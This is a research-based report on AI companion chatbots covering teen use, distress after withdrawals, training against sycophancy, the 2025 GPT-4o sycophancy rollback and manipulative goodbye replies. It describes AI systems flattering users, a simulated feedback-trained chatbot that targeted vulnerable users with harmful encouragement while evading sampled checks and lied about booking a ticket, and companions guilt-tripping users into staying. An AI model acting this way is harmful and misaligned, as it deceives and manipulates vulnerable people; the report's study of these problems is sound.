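Researchers know more about what teenagers had used the app for. *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), an article in The Week by the team behind *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, describes 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official community on the chat platform Discord. Some used "comfort bots", such as a favourite character from a book who consoled them when they had their period. Others wrote long stories, one of them a three-book saga. Many of the characters they created were moody or mischievous rather than flattering.

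In 19% of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, teenagers were frustrated with how much they used the app, and in 13% they put it ahead of everything else in their lives. Some skipped meals or classes to keep chatting.

One team studied an official fan community and the other searched Reddit for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so neither study shows what a typical teenager did. Both kinds of use existed, though, and the ban ended open-ended chats for the teenager writing a saga as well as for the one skipping class. If flattery was the only concern, the ban took more from the writer than it needed to.

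### Reactions in the first two weeks

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of withdrawals, identifies 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. These include Character.AI's restrictions on minors, the changes to Replika, Soulmate's closure and the removal of GPT-4o. Safety concerns, legal pressure or other outside rules contributed to half of them, and commercial reasons to 11.

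For 19 of these events, the researchers collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to estimate how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the emotional tone of language associated with grief. To allow for changes that affected everyone, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

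On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a withdrawal, and the language of grief became more intense. Reactions tended to be worse when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, or when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

The choice of events probably exaggerates the average reaction. Do and colleagues included a change only if there was already evidence that people had reacted badly, unless users had lost the companion completely. A withdrawal can also draw distressed people into a forum while contented ones don't post. The rise in suicidal language is still worrying, but the study does not show that suicides or attempts increased, and two weeks is too short to tell whether people recovered.

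### Is distress evidence of dependence?

Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported Character.AI's ban but warned that some young people might harm themselves if they lost their companions too quickly. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she said a child might feel as if a best friend or boyfriend had just died. Halpern asked California's health department to warn parents, but the department did not tell KQED whether it would.

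Her warning rests partly on the death of Garcia's son. He became despondent after his mother took away his phone as a punishment, and she later saw his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. But he had also spent months in intense conversations with a chatbot, and Nolan reports that he died minutes after talking to it again. His death therefore cannot show how dangerous losing access was by itself.

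Others see the distress as a reason to end the relationship. Namvarpour and colleagues classify teenagers' anguish over deleted characters as withdrawal, one of six signs of behavioural addiction. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who was troubled by the GPT-4o protest because the model had made people so attached to it that they fought its removal. On this view, letting upset users block a change would protect the products that create the strongest dependence.

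Users' distress at losing a chatbot does not by itself show that the attachment was harmful, because people also grieve for things that are good for them. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 120 Replika users, who expected to mourn a pet (75 out of 100) more than their Replika (64), and few people would call attachment to a pet an addiction. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found that knowing their companion was software did not protect users from grief or guilt.

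Skipped meals, missed classes and repeated failed attempts to quit are better evidence of dependence, and some teenagers on Character.AI described all of these. The best test would be how they were doing six months after the ban. The ban was probably worth the early distress if they slept better and saw more of their friends, but probably not if they were just as isolated and had lost their main comfort.

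Halpern's warning is consistent with these users being dependent. The people who would gain most from stopping may also be most at risk in the first weeks after they stop. Those weeks are also the most dangerous for patients leaving methadone treatment.

### Gradual endings, notice and other support

Companies have rarely prepared users for a withdrawal. In 20 of the 30 events listed by Do and colleagues, users did not get adequate notice, and in 22 they got no practical help. One event involved Moxie, a talking robot for children aged five to ten, whose maker closed after an investment round collapsed.

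| Withdrawal | Notice | Help for users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | None | Existing users could switch back after seven weeks | More negative posts and more mentions of mental health problems |
| Soulmate, 2023 | About a week | None | Most of 58 users surveyed recreated their companion elsewhere |
| Moxie | Yes | Software to preserve its basic functions | Families still faced emotional and technical difficulties |
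| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Restored within days for paying users | Protest; effects on health unknown |
| Character.AI for under-18s, 2025 | Four weeks | Shrinking time limit; lists of other forums and mental health resources | No outcome study |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Two weeks | Newer models in the same app | Larger protest; effects on health unknown |

Character.AI's shrinking time limit is the only gradual phase-out in the table. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told KQED that it was better than stopping overnight but still too fast. He also wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians instead of leaving them to find help from a list. Both proposals are sensible, but without data on how the teenagers fared, nobody can tell whether four weeks was too short or whether anyone used the list.

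The evidence for giving notice is slightly better. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they had been warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end. The warning helped strongly attached users most. But losing a companion of two years is much harder than finishing an experiment, and the February protest over GPT-4o shows that notice does not make people accept a decision.

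Notice of a withdrawal may work better if it makes clear that the decision is final. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed posts from five Reddit communities and found that people who thought a change could be undone kept trying to fix their companion. Those who had chosen to end the relationship found more closure. A company could give users some of that control by letting them pick their last day within a set period and say goodbye.

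In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a real option to switch back to the old version reduced mourning. But if the old version flattered people into bad decisions, those who switch back will get the same bad advice as before.

Letting users export their chat histories involves a similar trade-off. Inflection allowed this for its chatbot Pi when it turned to business customers. The history may comfort users who have lost a companion, but it also makes the companion easier to rebuild on a service with fewer safeguards. That drawback is small when a company closes for lack of money, but larger when a regulator has shut down a product because it was dangerous.

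Companies could also close a product to new users and let existing ones stay. Luka did something like this when it restored erotic role-play only to people who had joined before February 2023. If a ban on minors worked this way, nobody would lose a companion overnight, and the remaining teenagers would all reach 18 within a few years. But existing users include the people the chatbot is harming now, so this approach makes sense only if sudden loss is more dangerous than continued use.

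Whether a withdrawal is worth the distress it causes also depends on how long the benefits last. In the invented example from the earlier policy comparison, reforming a chatbot reduced harm from 20,000 to 11,000 units a month. If the change also caused 18,000 units of distress once, the reduction would offset that distress in two months. A ban that pushed users to worse services would never offset the distress it caused, because it would add to the harm every month.

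## Can chatbots be trained to flatter less?

Developers can train a chatbot to flatter much less. In the companies' own tests, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic flatter at most about half as often as their predecessors. But this training can also make a chatbot reject valid objections, and making a chatbot warmer tends to make it more agreeable again. Companies that sell companionship also have less reason to reduce flattery, and nobody has yet measured whether reducing it leaves users better off.

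### Where in training flattery begins

Raters' slight preference for agreement can make a model strongly sycophantic during training, but models often seem to be sycophantic before any rater is involved. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a copy from every major stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was present before training on human preferences started. It came from the text that the models first learned to predict, and from instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

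*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 model versions from five families and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every model with further training did so at least sometimes. When the user also proposed a different answer, most of the models with further training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

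A company that only changed how raters score replies would therefore leave some causes of flattery in place. *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends starting with the choice of training text. Still, later training can greatly increase or reduce flattery, whatever its origin, and costs much less to repeat than the first stage.

### Changing the reward

The most direct method is to penalize flattery during training. A second language model scores each reply for sycophancy, and the developer subtracts a multiple of that score from the reward. In the earlier invented example, raters' preferences gave the more flattering of two replies an advantage of 0.2, and training raised the model's rate of flattery from 50% to 88%. If the flattering reply also loses 0.3 for sycophancy, its reward is 0.1 lower than the other reply's, and the same formula gives a flattery rate of about 27%.

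OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average score on a fixed set of test conversations fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. The version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

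OpenAI trained GPT-5 on one sycophancy score and tested it with another, or perhaps the same one, so the model may partly have learned to score well rather than to flatter less. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is more convincing, although OpenAI designed that measurement too.

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, which credited a reply for resisting pressure, keeping to the material supplied, holding a consistent position, not agreeing automatically and getting the facts right. The model wrote several replies to each message, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. Sycophancy fell on every measure in all five models tested. On a separate benchmark, in which the user hints at an answer, it fell by up to 17 percentage points, even though the training had included no such hints.

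This reward partly depends on knowing the right answer, and there is no reference answer for a quarrel between sisters. A grader can still check whether the chatbot gave a confident verdict after hearing only one side.

### Training on examples of warranted disagreement

Developers can also train a model with examples of when to disagree. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on made-up questions and answers in which the truth did not depend on the user's opinion. The models became significantly less sycophantic on questions they had not seen.

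Anthropic has tried something similar with personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the source of the finding that a quarter of Claude's conversations about relationships contained sycophancy. It also identifies a likely reason. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects, and sycophancy was twice as common when they pushed back (18% against 9%). Anthropic then trained newer models in four steps:

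1. Researchers identified how people push back when Claude gives in, for instance by criticising its first assessment or supplying a flood of one-sided detail.
2. They built invented relationship problems around these patterns.
3. Claude wrote two replies to each problem.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written description of how the model should behave.

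To test the result, the researchers had the new model continue real conversations in which an older model had been sycophantic, treating the earlier replies as its own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, and it improved on other subjects too.

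In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the invented problems, because other parts of the training changed at the same time.

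Training a chatbot to flatter less can make it stubborn. Suppose the chatbot tells the girl who cancelled on her sister that an hour's notice was short, and she replies that she was in hospital. The chatbot should change its mind, but it might not if its training simply rewarded it for sticking to its answers. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this problem and argues that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to learn from new evidence. A test that counts only how often a chatbot gives in would score the stubborn reply as a success.

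A chatbot can also become needlessly discouraging. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Tracking both faults is sensible, since a model could score perfectly on a sycophancy test by criticising everyone.

### Instructions and internal adjustments

Changing a model's instructions is quicker than retraining it. Developers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, which is text it reads before every conversation, and they can add a sentence telling it not to flatter. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) tested this on six models by measuring how much a model's agreement shifted when a question's wording leaned one way rather than the other. An instruction to avoid sycophancy reduced the shift moderately, but sometimes increased it.

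A different instruction told the models to consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, and it brought the shift close to zero in all six. Before reassuring the girl, for example, a chatbot would consider how it would have replied if she had written that she felt guilty about letting her sister down. The models still responded to real evidence, so the method seems to avoid stubbornness. But this was a test of wording, and a chatbot that compares two versions of the girl's question still has only her account of the evening.

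OpenAI found system prompts easy to change but less powerful than further training. They are most useful in an emergency.

The last method changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it writes. Researchers collect flattering and candid replies to the same messages, record the activations for each kind, and subtract the candid average from the flattering one. The difference is a direction, v, that roughly corresponds to flattery. They then replace each activation h with h − αv, where α sets the strength of the correction. Kirk and colleagues used a similar technique to turn relationship-seeking up and down in their month-long trial.

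In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues reduced sycophancy this way in two small open models, but strong corrections also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The side effect was smaller when the researchers used the direction during training to keep a model from becoming sycophantic. *A Few Bad Neurons* takes a narrower approach. It uses a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features to find those related to sycophancy, then retrains only on them. This method needs neither a separate reward model nor a large set of examples.

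All of this requires access to the inside of the model, so a companion app that rents its model from another company usually can't do it, though it can still rewrite the system prompt.

### How user feedback made ChatGPT flatter more

Training a chatbot on its users' approval can make it harmful. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a language model play users who rated a chatbot thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process. Within a few rounds, a model that had started out almost entirely harmless was encouraging simulated users to take drugs or steal if they rewarded that encouragement. Another version lied that it had booked a ticket.

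The most alarming result came when only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details suggesting they were gullible or over-dependent, and gave them that encouragement while giving the other 98% proper advice. A company checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

Two fixes mostly failed. Mixing in safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely changed its behaviour towards the vulnerable users. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests often showed little or no increase in sycophancy.

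These users were simulated, and the signs that someone was vulnerable were probably more obvious than in real life. But the result didn't depend on having many vulnerable users, and real people do reward flattery.

The following April, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used to train a new version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

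For instance, suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.1 lower than the alternative, as in the example above, while users' ratings score it 0.3 higher. If the developer gives the main reward 60% of the weight and the ratings 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.06 higher overall. The model then flatters about 65% of the time instead of 27%, even though the main reward has more weight.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, as one would expect of people being flattered. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

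OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users like the model. GPT-5, with its sycophancy score, followed in August. No public evidence shows that the April version singled out vulnerable users as the simulated chatbot did, but OpenAI had no test that would have detected this.

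### Can a chatbot be both warm and candid?

Chatbots trained to write warmly seem to pick up the common human habit of softening the truth to spare a friend's feelings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

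The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four kinds of question. The paper's summary puts the increase at 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average for ordinary questions was 7.4. It depended on what else the user said:

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 7 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5 |
| Sadness | 12 |
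| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12 |

So warmth did the most damage when users were sad or mistaken, which are times when people might well turn to a companion.

Warmth itself seems to be responsible for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of mathematics and broad knowledge, apart from one small model on one test, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two models on colder versions of the same replies, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be.

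Warmth and candour may still be compatible, since the researchers trained for warmth without also rewarding accuracy. A developer could reward both at once, and there is some indication that this works. Soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI made it friendlier. The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but it published no figures.

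Warmth and flattery are easier to separate in their effects on users than in training. The harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not depend on tone, so a companion could stay affectionate and change only what it endorses. For example, it could be both warm and candid by saying, "That sounds like a horrible evening, and I think you should ring her." But the experiment with warm models suggests that a model trained to offer the sympathy won't reliably add the candid advice unless developers specifically train and test for it.

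### How companion apps answer vulnerable users

Most of the published progress concerns general assistants. Companies that make companion apps have a stronger motive to keep people attached, because they sell attachment. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. In about two-fifths of cases, the companion tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger. But one of the six apps, designed for well-being, never did this, so companion apps don't have to behave this way.

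*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond when users are distressed, seek help or express a strong belief. The researchers used 145 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and 386 from an experiment in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. A language model sorted about 47,000 messages into types, and the researchers estimated how likely each chatbot was to respond in a particular way.

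When users described inner distress, such as self-doubt, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer advice or practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika tended to ask questions and offer care. Character.AI was 11 points more likely than either of the others to validate users' feelings and 5 to 7 points more likely to agree with their beliefs.

When users expressed a strong belief, however, there was no clear difference in how often the three agreed. GPT-4.1 was 7 percentage points less likely than Character.AI to push back, set a boundary or refer the user elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because the users and settings differed and the software that sorted the messages missed about two-thirds of such replies. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a general assistant is more candid than a companion app.

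GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks, asking distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. When their distress was internal, it increasingly set limits or referred them to outside help instead of challenging them. A chatbot that asks fewer questions is less likely to learn about the other side of a quarrel, though GPT-4.1 may have asked fewer because it already had information from earlier sessions. A test that sends a chatbot a single message would not detect these changes.

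Chu and colleagues also found signs that GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, but they treat this finding as exploratory. If larger studies confirm it, the chatbot would be asking the fewest questions of the people who most need a second opinion.

OpenAI has started to test for some of these problems. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. At the same time, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance, which checks whether the model encourages unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. On tests of emotional reliance for under-18s, GPT-6 Astra did better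 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

### Would users leave for a more flattering rival?

A company that cuts flattery may worry about losing customers. Suppose, as an invented example, that two companion apps have a million users each. If only one becomes candid, 200,000 of its users move to the other. If both do, users have no more flattering rival to move to, but 50,000 users of each app give up on companions altogether. A company might therefore refuse to act alone but accept a minimum standard that applied to everyone, because it would lose 50,000 users instead of 200,000.

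It is unclear how many users a company would lose by making its chatbot flatter less. A small majority of people in one experiment chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot over two alternatives, and the users who tested the April update to GPT-4o liked it. But ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users that April to about 800 million in October, two months after a far less sycophantic model became the default. It might have grown for other reasons, and most people use ChatGPT for work or information, where flattery is of little use. An app that sells romance could lose many more users.

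Companies probably know more about this than they have published. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that regulators should ask them, including whether they have compared flattering and candid versions of a chatbot to see which keeps more users or sells more subscriptions. In a later set of proposals (Georgetown Law, 2025), three former federal officials argue that firms are unlikely to adopt strong measures voluntarily, because such measures may conflict with how the firms make money. Their proposals include independent audits, separating decisions about revenue from those about safety, and recalling a chatbot if its maker can't control dangerous sycophancy.

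A minimum standard would have to cover general assistants as well as companion apps, but it could be fairly modest. For example, it could prohibit chatbots from declaring someone else at fault after hearing only the user's side, without restricting jokes, pet names or romance.

Another option is the compromise mentioned earlier, a candid default that adults can change. After the April update, OpenAI pointed out that no single personality can suit 500 million people, and promised a choice of several. This could keep customers who want a friendlier chatbot, and it gives a company something to offer besides flattery. But Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that a "warm" setting may also make a chatbot err more and agree with users more. Telling one model to be warm raised its error rate by up to 14 percentage points when users stated a false belief. Each setting therefore needs its own sycophancy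 test, because testing only the default will produce a misleadingly good score.

Publishing those scores is the cheapest of the proposals. Customers and journalists could compare products and would see if a company made its chatbot more flattering to win users. But the scores are not yet comparable, because GPT-5's 0.052 and Claude's 9% come from different conversations, definitions and graders. Georgetown Law also complains that when OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, it warned that later figures might not be comparable.

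An outside comparison could give a different picture from the companies' own. Researchers at Stanford tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described. But three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user, according to Gubailovsky's Russian-language article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*. Both comparisons could be right, since a company may improve on its own previous model while the industry as a whole gets worse.

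### What the tests leave out

Public benchmarks could provide a common score, but many of them test whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer. This kind of sycophancy is the easiest to measure, but it probably isn't the kind that damages friendships. Newer benchmarks cover social sycophancy and conversations of several turns, but these conversations are much shorter than a months-long relationship with a companion that remembers everything the user has said. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

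Most importantly, the tests measure what the chatbot writes, not what happens to the person reading it. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing people afterwards. The trials that did follow users lasted no more than about a month and used chatbots built or adjusted for research. It is therefore unknown whether a 70% fall in sycophantic replies reduces harm by 70% or hardly at all. If most of the harm comes from a few very long conversations, the average reply could become much less sycophantic without helping the people in those conversations.

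Companies could fairly easily test how a more candid chatbot affects its users. They already give new versions to a random group of users before releasing them to everyone. With users' consent, a company could keep one group on the old version for six months, give another a more candid one, and then ask both groups about their friendships, quarrels and mood. OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction is a step towards this, but a user can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that has estranged her from her sister.

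## Do warnings, reminders, time limits and parental controls help?

Most of these measures do little against flattery. Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them makes them trust it less, but barely changes how sure they are afterwards that they were right. Break prompts and time limits change how long people talk, and crisis referral is for emergencies. Some of these tools may still be worth having, because they are cheap to provide and barely restrict users who are doing fine.

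The measures differ in what they try to prevent:

| Measure | What happens | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice | A label states that the chatbot isn't a person | Mistaking it for a human |
| Flattery warning | A label states that it may agree with users who are wrong | Flattery |
| Repeated reminder | The AI notice returns during long conversations | Attachment |
| Break prompt | A message suggests stopping | Time spent |
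| Session limit | The conversation ends after a set time | Time spent |
| Parental controls | A parent sets hours, switches off features or receives alerts | Time spent and crises |
| Crisis referral | The user sees a helpline number | Suicide and self-harm |
| Attachment screening | Software looks for signs of dependence | Attachment |
| Safer-use lesson | Users learn how to question a reply | Flattery, if the lesson covers it |

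Only the flattery warning and some of the lessons deal with the chatbot's bias.

### Notices and flattery warnings

A notice that the user is talking to an AI can help only people who didn't already know, and there seem to be very few of them. Small print on ChatGPT's home screen identifies it as an AI chatbot (screenshot in WUWM, 2026), and Character.AI has put a similar disclaimer in its chats. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot, about a third of them without any label. In that group, at least 98% knew it was an AI, and 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

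A warning about flattery gives people information they may lack. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a quarrel of their own with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat with the words "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." They rated the chatbot's moral trustworthiness 0.18 standard deviations lower than people who saw no banner, and were slightly less inclined to use it again.

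But the warning had no clear effect on how right participants thought they had been, or on their willingness to make amends. A longer version, which added that flattery harms people's relationships, did no better. The confidence intervals are consistent with a small benefit, a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right participants felt. In Cheng and colleagues' live conversations, flattery raised that feeling by roughly 0.6 standard deviations compared with criticism, so even at the top of that range a warning would undo only about a third of the effect.

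Warnings work much better against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. A few sentences explaining that chatbots can have motives and may present one side of an issue cut the change in attitudes by 48%. In a study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a chatbot arguing for a policy moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, 13.1 points with an AI label, and 6.3 points when the label also disclosed the chatbot's purpose and instructions.

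One explanation is that people welcome a reason to resist arguments against their views. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot mostly argued against what participants already believed, so the warning helped them keep their opinions. To heed a warning about flattery, people have to doubt something they would like to believe. This is probably part of the answer, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked differently on people who already supported the policy.

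Politics as a subject doesn't seem to explain the difference. *Warning labels* cites a study by Marvel and Ju in which flattering chatbots made people overconfident about political questions despite warnings. *Warning labels* also suggests that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of its banners reduced that feeling.

A flattery warning could still do some good by making people use the chatbot less, even if each conversation remained as harmful. However, the experiment found only a small drop in people's willingness to return, and it measured only what they said they would do.

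### Can "I am not human" do harm?

Some chatbots repeat the notice that they are AI during long conversations, and a few states now require this. The reminders are meant to make users less attached by keeping them aware that the chatbot has no feelings.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that such reminders may fail or even backfire. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. People in relationships with chatbots already know that they aren't talking to a person, and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder that their only support isn't a person may make someone who is already isolated feel more alone.

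Users' accounts support parts of this. One teenager quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues could speak freely because "there was no real person in the conversation who could judge me." *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts about Character.AI, describes a user whose chatbot had claimed to be real and who was upset by knowing it was artificial.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that in extreme cases a reminder could lead to suicidal thoughts, because a user may want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They point to a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide. The message shows that someone can have this wish, but not that a reminder would cause it.

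Their paper argues from related research and does not include a trial of reminders. The *Warning labels* experiment is somewhat reassuring, since a constant AI notice did not make people feel less understood. But it covered only one short conversation, and the researchers did not select lonely people. A fair test would recruit isolated users, give half of them reminders for several weeks and compare loneliness and distress between the two groups.

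Researchers also disagree about when a reminder should appear. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think it may do less harm when a conversation is not emotionally intense. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, propose showing a notice when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. They argue that people often start confiding without meaning to, for example while asking for help with a tense email.

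Both concerns are reasonable, and they may apply to different people. Someone who has just begun to confide could benefit from noticing the change, while someone who has relied on a companion for two years has little to learn from it. Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to encourage users to share the same worry with a friend, relative or professional. Unlike a bare "I am not human", this suggests something to do, but it is of little help to someone who has nobody to call. No trial has yet tested any of these notices.

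### Break prompts and session limits

In August 2025 OpenAI added messages to ChatGPT that suggest a break during long sessions. Character.AI introduced a notification that appears after an hour of use. It later set a time limit for teenagers and gradually lowered it before closing open-ended chats to them.

Evidence from other products suggests that how a prompt interrupts people matters. Court documents reported on by NPR in 2024 show that TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after 60 minutes of use. Teenagers' average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. Almost everyone carried on after seeing the prompt, as with the pop-up messages on gambling sites.

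An app called one sec did better by interrupting people before they started. When users open a distracting app, it makes them wait a moment and then asks whether they still want to continue. In a 2023 study in *PNAS*, David Grüning and colleagues found that one sec's users gave up on opening the distracting app 36% of the time. But they had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, and many chatbot users don't want to.

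Making a chatbot slower to use can also lengthen the time people spend on it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One hid the chatbot's reply after 15 seconds, and another made users draft their own answer first. All six made the tasks take longer, but also made people feel the writing was more their own. Chen and Gero rejected a design with a long wait because it risked feeling like a punishment. Writing tasks are very different from companionship, but drafting an answer first might also help in a quarrel, because the girl who cancelled on her sister would have to think the matter through before reading the chatbot's judgment.

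Even a time limit that people obey may miss much of the harm, because time spent is a poor measure of it. When Sharma and colleagues graded dependence in real conversations, they looked mainly at what happens when the AI is unavailable. They did not count someone who can function normally without it as dependent, however often that person uses it.

Short conversations can also have an effect. Shi and colleagues describe a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days, so a limit of an hour a day would not have affected any of them. Among those who discussed personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about such things fell by 10.3%, and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics.

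### Why an easy exit matters

A break prompt works only if the user then manages to leave, and companion apps often resist goodbyes, as noted earlier. To measure how often, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two of the researchers read the replies and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user there:

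| App | Goodbyes that met with pressure to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline rate of 37% leaves out Flourish, a well-being app. The rate for all six apps is 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other companions claimed they would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

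In a test of whether this works, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, about 16 times as many, although the paper's summary puts the increase at up to 14 times. Even the reply "I exist solely for you, remember?" raised the average to 0.93 messages.

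The hint worked by making people curious, and the more forceful replies often worked by making them angry. None of them worked because people enjoyed them. Among those who wrote again after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

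An extra minute and a half does little harm by itself, but a companion that pleads with the user to stay works against an app's suggestion to take a break. A hard limit would end the conversation anyway, but the user might leave feeling guilty and return as soon as the limit reset. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes companions that appear to need daily attention, which can make users feel obliged to keep coming back. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study, one teenager's character seemed upset whenever the teenager planned to be away.

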